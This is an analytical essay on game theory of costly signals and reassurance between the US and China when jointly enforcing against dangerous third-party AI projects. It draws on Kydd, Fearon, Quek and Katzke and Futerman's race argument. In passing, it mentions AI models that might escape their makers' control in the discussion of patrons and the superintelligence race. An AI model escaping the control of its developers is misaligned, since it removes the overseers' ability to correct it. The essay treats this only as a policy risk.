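# Costly signals and reassurance in US–China enforcement against third-party AI projects

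## The trust problem in joint AI enforcement

Under joint AI enforcement, the United States and China would act, together or in parallel, to stop or limit dangerous AI projects run by third parties. A third party is any state, firm or group other than the two governments, so a start-up in California and a military laboratory in another country both count. Each government controls some of what these projects need, such as chips, rented computing power and money. Neither has much reason to use that control against a project if it expects the other to keep the project going.

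As of December 2026, the US and Chinese governments have an official AI dialogue and an agreed channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They have no known agreement to enforce anything jointly. Their leaders' latest meeting, in Shenzhen in November, added only an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

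### A project that runs through both countries

Suppose a company in a third country is training a model that the US and Chinese governments both think is dangerous, because it could help a small team design a pathogen or break into power grids. The company bought its first chips from an American supplier and has since added Chinese ones. It rents extra computing power from American and Chinese cloud firms. An American investment fund holds a large stake in the company, and the host government has close ties to Beijing.

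Stopping the company would require both governments to act. The United States would have to block further chip sales, order American cloud firms to close the company's accounts and make the fund withdraw. China would have to do the same with its own chipmakers and cloud firms, and pressure a host government it would rather not offend. Each would also have to tell the other what it knows about where the chips are and who pays for them, since neither sees the whole supply chain.

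Either government could easily cheat. It could announce an order and never check whether resellers obey it. It could also shield a client: Beijing might let the work move into a laboratory of the friendly host state and describe it as civilian research, while Washington might decide that the fund's stake falls outside the rules. Free-riding requires no deception, because a government that expects its partner to stop the project can leave the partner to bear the lost sales and the anger of allies. Either side could also use intelligence shared for the operation for other purposes. American officials could learn from a Chinese list of the company's suppliers how Chinese chips reach foreign buyers, and Chinese officials could find hints about Washington's sources in an American list.

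If Washington asked to shut down a data centre in a third country, Chinese officials would have to consider whether its target was a dangerous model or a Chinese customer. Their suspicion would be easy to understand given current US policy. In mid-November 2026, AsiaOne reported, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

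### Unable or unwilling

Suppose both governments have promised to act, but the training run continues and American analysts trace a new batch of chips to a Chinese reseller. Washington would find it hard to tell whether Beijing had tried and failed to stop the reseller or had never meant to stop it.

There is a serious risk that joint enforcement will fail. Xiao (2026), writing from a security institute at Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that both governments still need to build significant capacity, because companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI risks while officials hold the authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-through, a leaders' endorsement of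 talks produces "a channel rather than a process".

Governments can act quickly against firms within their jurisdiction. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the US government sent the AI company Anthropic an export control order in June 2026 restricting foreign access to two of its models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the one that was publicly available. This is good evidence about US power over an American company, but much weaker evidence about US power over a reseller two countries away.

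It matters whether a partner is unable or unwilling to enforce, because the remedies differ. A willing partner that lacks capacity needs money, training and technical help. The same help would make an unwilling partner better at cheating, since anyone who learns how the other side tracks chips also learns how to hide them. An unwilling government therefore has an incentive to claim incapacity. Budgets and technical assessments can settle most questions about what a government is able to do, but its willingness is harder to observe, and signalling theory in international relations deals mainly with willingness.

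### Two games that look alike

Two simple game theory models describe the choice the governments face. In both tables below, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters. "Cheating" covers everything from ignoring a third-party project to misusing intelligence.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

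| | China enforces | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **US enforces** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US cheats** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each government does better by cheating, whatever the other does. It gets 12 rather than 10 if the other enforces, and 1 rather than 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to enforce and get 10 each. Signals of goodwill don't change this. If China convinced the United States that it would enforce, the United States would still do best by cheating, and would get 12 from it instead of 1. To get enforcement, the two governments would have to change the payoffs, through penalties or through repeated dealings in which cheating now means losing cooperation later.

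The trust dilemma changes a single figure, the reward for cheating a partner that enforces, from 12 to 2:

| | China enforces | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **US enforces** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US cheats** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists also call this the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a hare. Each government now does best by matching the other, enforcing if the other enforces (10 against 2 for cheating) and cheating if the other cheats (1 against 0 for enforcing). Both enforcing and both cheating are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by switching alone. Which one the governments reach depends on what each expects of the other, so evidence about a partner's intentions can change what a government does.

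The imaginary company above could put the two governments in either game, depending largely on whether it can replace the chips it loses. If American and Chinese chips can substitute for each other, the governments face roughly the trust dilemma, because one that enforces alone makes a sacrifice for little result while the other's suppliers keep selling. If the company needs both kinds of chip to train its model, either government can stop it alone, and each is tempted to let the other do so.

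Whether a patron shields a project also depends on the kind of danger the project poses. A model that might escape its makers' control threatens the patron along with everyone else, so the patron has good reason not to shield it. But if the model would reliably serve its owner, the patron may well value it more than the partnership.

### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the superpowers' own rivalry over AI has the second structure. The payoffs in the second table are theirs, with new labels. They consider a race to build artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in almost every kind of mental work. They accept the premises behind the view that the United States must build it first, and use those premises to argue against that view.

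The first premise is that superintelligence would give the state that builds it a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, the leap in capability has to be sudden, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and the system has to undermine an opponent's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The second premise is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and put their own survival first.

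Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these premises. A rival that sees the project coming has reason to attack its data centres while it still can. Capabilities that grow fast enough to overturn the military balance are also the hardest to control. Whoever controls the finished system could overpower every domestic check on their power, which would undermine the project's purpose of defending liberal democracy. A state gains from the race only if it survives all three dangers. Each state would therefore rather see nobody build superintelligence than race to build it, and will race only if it believes that others will.

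The argument depends on that ranking. The decisive advantage that makes the race dangerous also makes winning valuable, and a government confident that it could deter an attack and control the system would put the reward for cheating closer to 12 than to 2. Katzke and Futerman assume their premises without defending them, which is fair in an internal critique, and they show that one common argument for racing undermines itself. Whether leaders in Washington and Beijing see matters this way is a separate question. The two governments may not even share the same starting point, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contends that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of such a race.

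Katzke and Futerman write that a state should cooperate as long as the probability *p* that the other is cooperating stays above a critical level, and that this level falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. With their payoffs, cooperating yields 10*p* on average and cheating yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Cooperating is therefore better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%, so restraint would require very little trust.

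But an example elsewhere in the same paper sets a very high threshold for trust. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it races even though it is 80% confident of Chinese restraint. It would hold back only if that confidence rose above 90%.

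The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how bad betrayal is. In the table, a betrayed state gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got from mutual cheating, while in the example betrayal is as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the example leaves out the risks of war and of upheaval at home. Including those risks would lower the confidence required. If racing carried a 40% total chance of disaster, 60% confidence would be enough. Still, their conclusion that verification "could be far from perfect" depends heavily on how bad betrayal would be.

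The argument is weaker still when applied to third parties. Katzke and Futerman expect that an agreement would hardly need enforcing, since no rational state would want superintelligence once it trusted the others to abstain. But a terrorist group or a profit-seeking firm may not reason like a state bent on survival, and Katzke and Futerman mention malicious use by non-state actors only in a footnote. They also rely on detection, arguing that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide, though they concede that distributed training or better algorithms could change this. Such changes would help small developers most. Part of the argument still applies to the two enforcers. If each fears the third party's project more than it wants it, each will act, provided that it expects the other to act as well.

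### Sincere and insincere partners

Neither government can be sure which payoff table applies to the other. Theorists call a state's hidden preferences its type. A sincere partner has the payoffs of the trust dilemma and prefers mutual enforcement to exploiting the other side's cooperation. An insincere partner has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. It would let the other do the work, shield its own clients or use the access it gained for its own advantage. Even two sincere governments can fail to cooperate if each cheats because it believes the other is insincere.

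Some cooperation avoids the trust problem. MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to avoid bargains altogether and favour "parallel" action, in which each side adopts a safety measure because it thinks the measure is sensible in itself. They take the term from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Their model is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Arrangements like this need little trust because neither side's policy depends on the other's, but for the same reason each side learns little about what its partner will do when enforcement means losing a client. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines must wait until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Xiao also thinks progress in official talks depends on a minimum of mutual confidence, and considers the main obstacles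 more political than technical.

Reassurance is action meant to convince another state that one's intentions are cooperative. The easiest way to attempt it is to state those intentions, and the two sides' statements already sound close. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in May 2026 of a protocol to keep advanced models away from nonstate actors, and Xiao names misuse by such actors as perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation. Such statements are cheap talk, meaning that a government sacrifices nothing by making them, whether or not they are true. They can help two sincere governments decide what to do first, but they cannot show that either is sincere, because an insincere government would make them too.

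A costly signal is an action that shows sincerity because an insincere partner would be less willing to take it. A large new agency for tracking chips may be a weak signal despite its expense, since an insincere government might want one anyway to watch its rivals. Beijing would send a stronger signal by ordering Chinese firms to abandon the company in the example before Washington had moved, because an insincere Beijing would be giving up the client it meant to protect. The American equivalent would be to force the investment fund to sell its stake. The other side would still have to judge how much the client or the stake was worth, since an insincere government could give up something worthless as easily as a sincere one.

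## How a costly signal separates sincere from insincere partners

The theory of costly signals began in 1973 with the economist Michael Spence's question of how employers could identify the more productive workers when every applicant has a reason to claim to be one. He argued that education could serve this purpose even if it taught nothing useful for the job. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of the work for which Spence shared a Nobel prize, lays out the reasoning. Studying takes less effort for productive people, so if employers pay graduates more, productive applicants find a degree worth the effort and the others don't. Employers then turn out to be right about graduates and keep paying them more. The higher wage is the same for everyone, so a signal like this works only if its cost differs enough among the senders.

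Spence's model also allows an outcome in which nobody studies. If employers think a degree means nothing, they offer everyone the average wage, and no applicant has a reason to get one. So a signal works only if its audience already treats the action as informative. If Beijing sincerely ordered Chinese firms to drop a client, but Washington took the order for routine trade policy, the firms would lose the client without Washington being reassured.

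In international relations, Robert Jervis made a similar distinction in 1970. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, describes it as one between "signals", which a state can send cheaply, and "indices", which are too costly or too much a part of the state itself to fake. Scholars now call the first cheap talk and the second costly signals. In 1978 Jervis used the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to show how states that only want to be safe can end up arming against each other and fighting.

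The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on these foundations. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will.

### How much trust joining requires

Suppose Washington is deciding whether to join an operation against the imaginary company that uses American and Chinese chips. If Beijing is sincere, the project stops, and Washington is better off by some amount g than if it had stayed out. If Beijing is insincere, Washington gives up sales and exposes its intelligence while the project continues, which leaves it worse off by l. Let p be the probability that Beijing is sincere. On average, joining brings pg − (1 − p)l, so Washington should join when

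p ≥ l / (g + l).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of sincerity at which joining is worth the risk. With g = 4 and l = 6, it is 6/10, or 0.6. If Washington puts the probability at 0.4, joining brings 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 6 = −2 on average, so Washington refuses even if Beijing is sincere.

The same formula explains why the two thresholds in *The Manhattan Trap* differ so much. Katzke and Futerman's payoff table has a gain of 8 and a loss of 1, which gives a threshold of one ninth. In their numerical example, the loss is nine times the gain, which gives 0.9.

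Washington could also lower the threshold without learning anything about Beijing. If keeping its most sensitive intelligence out of the operation reduced l from 6 to 2, the threshold would drop to a third, and a probability of 0.4 would be enough. Splitting the operation into smaller steps would have a similar effect. But an operation that risks very little may also achieve very little against a well-supplied project.

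The formula is slightly too generous because it assumes that a sincere Beijing would enforce. Beijing might be sincere but hold back because it mistrusts Washington. Suppose Washington sees a 70% chance that Beijing is sincere and an 80% chance that a sincere Beijing trusts Washington enough to act. The chance that Beijing will enforce is then 56%, just under the 60% threshold. Washington would therefore have to reassure Beijing as well as be reassured by it.

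### When a signal separates the types

A government will send a signal if its partner's trust is worth at least what the signal costs. Let c_s be the cost of the signal to a sincere government and B_s the value of the partner's trust to that government. For an insincere government the corresponding figures are c_i and B_i. The signal separates the two types when

c_s ≤ B_s and c_i > B_i.

A costly signal separates sincere from insincere governments when only a sincere government finds it worth sending. The partner can then tell which type it is dealing with by whether the government sends the signal. If both types would send it, or neither would, the partner learns nothing about which one it faces.

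Suppose being trusted is worth 5 to a sincere government and 3 to an insincere one. This could happen if a sincere government expects years of useful cooperation, while an insincere one expects its partner to catch it cheating and break off early. A signal that costs both of them 4 separates the types, because a sincere government gains 1 by sending it and an insincere one would lose 1. Any equal cost above 3 and up to 5 would work, but it is best to keep the cost as close to 3 as possible, since anything more is wasted. Spence reached the same conclusion about education, finding that the most efficient outcome is for productive workers to study just long enough to set themselves apart.

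Now suppose that trust is worth 8 to the insincere government. A signal that cost both governments the same would have to cost more than 8 to deter the insincere one and no more than 5 for the sincere one to send it, which is impossible. Spending money, however much, therefore can't show sincerity here. The signal has to cost the insincere government more, such as 9 when it costs the sincere one 4.

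This second case may well be the normal one. In the two payoff tables for the American and Chinese governments, a partner's trust raises a sincere government's payoff by 9, from 1 to 10, and an insincere government's by 11, from 1 to 12. Until it is found out, a government that plans to exploit its partner gains at least as much from the partner's trust as a sincere one does.

An action that hurts an insincere government more than a sincere one usually takes away something only the insincere government wanted to keep. If Beijing made Chinese firms abandon the company, a sincere government would lose only sales it expected to lose anyway once enforcement began, while an insincere one would also lose the access to the company's model that it had hoped to protect.

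### Signals that reveal only part of the truth

Few actions would separate the types completely. Some insincere governments would give up a client they care little about, and some sincere ones would hesitate for domestic reasons. Suppose 90% of sincere partners and 30% of insincere ones would send a given signal. As before, Washington begins with a probability of 0.4 that Beijing is sincere.

Imagine 100 partners like Beijing. Forty are sincere, and 36 of them send the signal. Sixty are insincere, and 18 of them send it. Of the 54 that send it, 36 are sincere, which is two thirds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

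(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67.

The signal raises Washington's confidence that its partner is sincere above the 0.6 threshold for joining. The average payoff from joining is now about 0.67 instead of −2, even though a third of the partners that send such a signal are insincere. A weaker signal would have been enough. Raising Washington's confidence from 0.4 to 0.6 requires a signal that sincere partners are 2.25 times as likely to send as insincere ones. If 90% of sincere partners would send it, up to 40% of insincere partners could send it too.

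Washington also learns something if Beijing doesn't send the signal. Only 4 of the 40 sincere partners would fail to send it, against 42 of the 60 insincere ones, so the probability that Beijing is sincere falls from 0.4 to about 0.09. If the signal were more painful, so that only 40% of sincere partners and 5% of insincere ones would send it, sending it would raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.84, but not sending it would lower the probability only to 0.30. Washington therefore shouldn't conclude much from Beijing's failure to make a very large sacrifice.

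A sincere partner may also do nothing because someone else is already doing the work. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a state can share another's goals and still leave the other to pursue them. In the late nineteenth century, Britain had difficulty judging whether a rising and protectionist United States opposed an open world economy or was benefiting from one while leaving Britain to maintain it. If Beijing left Washington to deal with the company, Washington would have the same difficulty judging Beijing's motives.

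This arithmetic depends on figures that nobody can observe. Washington would have to judge what share of insincere governments would give up a particular client, and two analysts could reasonably disagree by a factor of two. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows that the judgement that matters is how much more likely a sincere partner is than an insincere one to take the action, however much the partner gives up by taking it.

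### Kydd's two-round game

In Kydd's game, ordinary cooperation can carry unequal costs of this kind. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe the version they later tested. Two states play two rounds. In each round they decide simultaneously whether to cooperate, and after the first round each sees what the other did. Each state knows its own type but has only a probability for the other's. The first round's payoffs are the second's multiplied by a factor, here called k, so the first round matters little when k is small and as much as the second when k is 1.

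With "enforce" in place of "cooperate", their illustrative payoffs for one government are:

| | Partner enforces | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere government enforces** | 2 | −1 |
| **Sincere government cheats** | 1 | 0 |
| **Insincere government enforces** | 1 | −1 |
| **Insincere government cheats** | 2 | 0 |

If the governments met only once, a sincere one would gain 1 if both enforced and lose 1 if it enforced alone, so its trust threshold would be 0.5. With p at 0.4, below that threshold, two sincere governments would both cheat.

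The prospect of a second round changes this. Suppose k = 1 and each government expects a sincere partner to enforce in the first round and an insincere one to cheat. In that round, a sincere government gets an average of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 from enforcing and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 from cheating, so it gives up 0.2 by enforcing. An insincere government gets an average of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 from enforcing and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from cheating, so it gives up 1 by enforcing.

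A sincere partner that sees a government enforce in the first round will enforce in the second. That second-round enforcement is worth 2 to a government of either type, and the partner is sincere with probability 0.4, so the average benefit of enforcing in the first round is 0.8. A sincere government gives up 0.2 to get this benefit, while an insincere one would have to give up 1. The sincere government therefore enforces and the insincere one cheats, so each side knows the other's type after one round.

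Sincere and insincere governments lose equally when a partner exploits them. But an insincere government loses more by enforcing, because it also gives up a chance to exploit its partner, which a sincere government never wanted. In this sense, as Kydd put it, trustworthy actors are more willing to take risks for mutual cooperation.

The two types separate only when the size of the first round, k, is above 0.8 and no higher than 4. The cost is 0.2k for the sincere government and k for the insincere one, while the benefit stays at 0.8. If k is lower, an insincere government will also enforce so that it can cheat when more is at stake. If k is higher, even a sincere government will not take the risk.

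For any p below one half, the same calculation gives a range from 2p to 2p/(1 − 2p). A range exists however small p is, which is the basis for the claim in Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, that states which only seek security can reassure each other no matter how little they trust each other at first. But the range is very narrow when p is small. At p = 0.1 it runs from 0.2 to 0.25, so the first operation would have to matter between a fifth and a quarter as much as the main one. A government that can only guess at the other side's payoffs would need some luck to choose an operation in that range. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000) extended the idea of small opening gestures to groups of more than two.

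Other outcomes occur outside this range. When trust is high and the first round matters little, both types enforce in the first round, and insincere governments reveal themselves only in the second. When trust is low and the first round matters too much, everyone cheats throughout. When trust and first-round stakes are both low, insincere governments enforce some of the time, so the signal is informative but unreliable, like the one that raised Washington's estimate to 0.67. Everyone may also cheat in both rounds whatever the stakes, much as Spence's applicants may all decline to study. Kydd sets this outcome aside because it seems unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to do better, though that is less clear for Washington and Beijing.

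### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play this game for money at Purdue University. They ran 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each and collected 8,046 observations. In every game the software paired players at random and assigned each a type. Players knew their own type and the probability that their partner was sincere ("benign" in the study's terms). That probability was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as much as the second.

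In the second round, a sincere player earned $1 if both players cooperated, $0.67 for cheating a partner who cooperated, $0.33 if both cheated, and nothing for cooperating with a partner who cheated. An insincere player instead earned $1 for cheating a partner who cooperated and $0.67 if both cooperated, with the other amounts unchanged. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning $0.50 for a correct guess, and stated how confident they were.

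Yoder and Haynes designed their test to be easy for the theory to pass. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two sincere, fully rational players would always cooperate in the second round. If the theory did badly here, it would be unlikely to do better in the messier conditions of diplomacy.

Players responded to the stakes as Kydd's theory implies. As the first-round stakes rose, both types cooperated less in that round, and insincere players' cooperation declined sooner. Sincere players accounted for less than 60% of first-round cooperation at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Players understood this at least roughly, since a partner's cooperation raised their trust more when the stakes were higher. Pairs of sincere players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

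Pairs of sincere players cooperated much less often than the theory implies. With all levels of trust combined, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40%, when the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second. When players had a two-thirds chance of meeting a sincere partner, the rate peaked at 54%. When the chance was one third, sincere pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes, although the theory predicts reliable cooperation at some of those stakes.

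Kydd's claim that reassurance is possible at any initial level of trust therefore did not describe behaviour well. Yoder and Haynes don't think this refutes its logic, because the range of workable stakes shrinks as trust falls, and real players will miss a narrower range more often.

Much of the failure came from players who were too pessimistic. In situations where cooperating in the first round earned more on average, given how others actually played, sincere players still cheated 43.4% of the time. With high trust and a first round worth 0.6 times the second, cooperating at the start earned an average of $0.91, while cheating earned $0.65. The players who cheated anyway guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated, and they raised their trust less after seeing a partner cooperate.

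Yoder and Haynes allow that some of these players may have disliked risk, but they think many were assuming the worst, as offensive realists say states must. Offensive realists hold that states cannot know each other's intentions and cannot avoid competition. Only some people in the experiment assumed the worst, and it was irrational when they did, which suggests a trait of individuals more than a law of international politics.

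It is uncertain how far this carries over to governments. Yoder and Haynes suggest that officials may play more rationally than students, in which case they would cooperate more often. But unlike any government, the students knew the exact payoffs, the exact odds that their partner was sincere, and for certain what their partner had done. They also had at most a few dollars at stake per game. Washington and Beijing would probably start closer to the low-trust condition, so a government planning a signal should expect that even a sincere partner may not respond to it.

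### If cooperation pays, is it a signal?

Kydd's use of the term "costly signal" is open to objection, because the term ordinarily means something a state does mainly to change another's beliefs. Enforcing in the first round also benefits a sincere government immediately if its partner enforces too. When p is above one half, the government does better on average by enforcing in that round than by cheating, so enforcing is a sensible risk that involves no average loss, even if there is no second round.

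Yoder's later work contains a good reply, although it isn't addressed to this objection. Yoder writes that a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one. This holds in the game when p is two thirds and the first round is worth twice the second. A sincere government then gains two thirds of a point on average by enforcing in the first round instead of cheating. An insincere government would lose 2 points by enforcing and gain only 1.33 in the second round from the trust it won. It therefore cheats, and the types separate even though enforcing isn't costly to the sincere government.

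How well a signal separates sincere from insincere governments depends on its net cost to an insincere one, after subtracting whatever that government would gain from the action. Suppose Beijing shut down a reseller that had been supplying a dangerous AI project and also undercutting a state-owned chipmaker. A sincere Beijing would do this, but an insincere one might well do it too, to protect the chipmaker. Washington could find out how much revenue the reseller lost fairly easily, but it would learn little about Beijing's sincerity until it knew who had profited from the closure.

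Kydd's game also gives each player a single type, but a government might be sincere about some third parties and insincere about others. Beijing might gladly help to stop a terrorist group's model while protecting a laboratory in a friendly state, and Washington might likewise protect one in an allied state. An insincere government would lose almost nothing by helping against the terrorists, so its help would be poor evidence that it would also act against the laboratory.

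### Rising powers and shared uncertainty

Yoder also argues that existing models make reassurance look easier than it is, partly because they assume a fixed balance of power. An insincere state that is growing stronger has a strong reason to behave well for now, because good behaviour keeps others from opposing its rise, and it can exploit them later from a better position. This makes its partner's trust more valuable to it, so a signal has to be costlier to separate it from a sincere state.

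In Yoder's account, American observers in the early 2000s couldn't tell what China's cooperation with US-led institutions meant, because a China with incompatible goals would also have had good reason to cooperate. The United States hedged. Today, either government's cooperation would raise the same doubt if that government expected its AI industry to pull ahead. Yoder and Haynes cite models in which reassurance remains possible during such shifts, so growing power seems to make reassurance harder but not impossible.

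Kydd also assumes that states know what situation they are in and are unsure only of each other's preferences. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) studies the reverse case, in which states are unsure whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The answer depends on a fact about the world, such as whether military technology favours attack, and each state gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of that fact. Acharya and Ramsay prove that under their assumptions no state ever cooperates, even if both readings show beyond doubt that the game is a stag hunt.

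The proof starts with a state whose reading is so low that it is sure it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it cheats. In the simplest cases, a state with a slightly higher reading faces an even chance that its partner's reading is lower than its own, and a partner with a lower reading may cheat. If the state needs 60% confidence in its partner to cooperate, it cheats too. That gives a state with the next higher reading the same reason to cheat, and so on without end. In these cases the argument works only if the trust threshold is above one half. It would apply to Washington with g = 4 and l = 6, but not at the threshold of one ninth that follows from Katzke and Futerman's table.

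Acharya and Ramsay find that talking often doesn't help. If only one side can speak, a finite set of messages changes nothing, and under some conditions nothing changes even when both sides can speak. Yoder and Haynes answer that the model allows only cheap talk and so doesn't address costly signals. That is correct, but a costly signal in Kydd's sense is evidence about a state's preferences, and here the states are uncertain about the situation they share.

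Joint enforcement could easily involve doubts of this sort, for instance about whether the imaginary company can replace the chips it loses. If American and Chinese analysts studied that question separately, each side could reach the right answer and still worry that the other had reached a different one. A joint technical assessment would probably do more to settle that worry than another sacrifice by either government.

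## Kinds of cost and what powerful AI does to them

A government can bear the cost of a signal immediately or later, and it can bear that cost whatever happens or only if it breaks its word. Some of these costs can reveal what a government wants, while others remove the incentive to cheat without revealing it, which may reassure a partner just as well.

### Four ways to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it spends something it cannot get back, such as some of the resources used to mobilise troops. It ties its hands when it makes a commitment that voters or other governments would punish it for breaking. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying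 their hands carries a greater risk of war.

These two kinds of cost differ both in when they fall and in whether they depend on what the state does next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that two other combinations are possible, and named them instalment costs and reducible costs. The operation against the imaginary company that uses American and Chinese chips could involve all four:

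| Kind of cost | When it falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Enforcement example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk** | Now | No | Beijing compensates Chinese cloud firms for closing the company's accounts |
| **Tying hands** | Later | Yes, only a government that breaks its promise pays | The US president publicly promises to cut off every reseller that supplies the company |
| **Instalment** | Later | No | Beijing commits itself to paying for extra inspectors of chip exports for ten years |
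| **Reducible** | Now | Yes, a government that keeps its promise gets the money back | Both governments leave deposits with a neutral bank until auditors confirm that they enforced |

Most real signals mix several kinds of cost. Quek notes that if the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. But a government may stop paying instalments. If Beijing could dismiss its inspectors after a year, Washington would count only part of the promised expense, unless Beijing also tied its hands.

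Reducible costs usually appear in threats. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the US base at Guantánamo Bay. The evacuation had an immediate cost but would have reduced the cost of a war, which made the threat to fight more believable. To reassure with a reducible cost, a state must instead choose one that it recovers by keeping its promise to cooperate.

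Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over some territory, and that the threat had cost X, or would cost it, 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Each participant saw one kind of cost at one level and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
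|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Tying hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| **Instalment** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Reducible** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost helped only when X could recover it. For the other three kinds, a low-cost signal did no better than one with no cost, perhaps because a half-hearted gesture suggests weak resolve. The first column calls for some caution, because a threat with no cost is the same threat whichever kind of cost it lacks, yet the ratings ran from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone must have moved people a good deal. At the highest level, reducible and tying-hands costs did almost equally well.

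Officials may react similarly. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found that both of Fearon's signals affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a state's resolve, just as they affected the public's judgments. Both experiments concerned threats, however, and threats and reassurances differ in who gains most from being believed. A state that cares a lot about a territory gains more than others from scaring off an attacker, so it will give up more to do so. But the state that gains most from having a promise of restraint believed may be one that doesn't intend to keep it.

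*Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023), a paper from a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, was an early attempt to apply the four costs to AI. It counted public commitments to test models as tying hands; licensing rules and test facilities as sunk costs; and continuing checks on AI systems and on chips in data centres as instalments. Its examples of reducible costs included investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret, but this is a doubtful signal of intentions, since a government could recover the investment just as well with bad intentions as with good ones. A reducible cost can reassure others only if a government that breaks its promise cannot recover it.

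CSET was mainly concerned with miscalculation between competing states and companies, and it treated all four costs as useful tools. It also warned that companies may see costs differently from their home governments. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that public and private actions can send a powerful signal when they match. In joint enforcement, an American order to stop selling chips to a project would be a stronger signal if the chipmaker cancelled its contracts with the project the same day.

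### Signalling when the prize is dominance

The four costs work much less well when one state may be about to overpower all the others. Patell and Guest (2026) study this case in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. Whether a state would police third parties is a different question, so their answers need some adapting before they apply to joint enforcement.

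Like Katzke and Futerman, they consider a decisive advantage from AI that a rival might go to war to prevent, though they are not at all sure such an advantage is possible. The risk of war gives the United States its own reasons to offer reassurance.

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model. The United States, which may be restrained or aggressive, first chooses a signal. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States acquires the decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it gives an aggressive United States a prize and a restrained one nothing.

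Suppose that a preventive war would cost each side 20, that dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive United States, and that the rival would lose 80 if the United States exploited its advantage. The rival will attack unless it sees a convincing signal of restraint. A restrained United States would pay up to 20 for such a signal, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also gain dominance. No sunk cost can separate the two types, since the aggressive type would accept any cost that the restrained type would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Both types pay them whatever they do with the advantage, so an aggressive United States can pay, wait and then exploit its advantage.

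A signal would still separate the two types if it cost the aggressive type more than 120 and the restrained type very little, but the means of dominating others is probably the only thing worth that much to an aggressive state.

Tying hands, by contrast, penalizes a state only if it exploits its advantage. A penalty of 30 would still leave an aggressive United States with 70. A penalty of 100 or more would remove the gain, so both types would refrain. Both would also send the signal, so the rival still could not tell which type it faces, but it would no longer need to know. Patell and Guest prove that this outcome is possible only if the penalty is at least as large as the prize.

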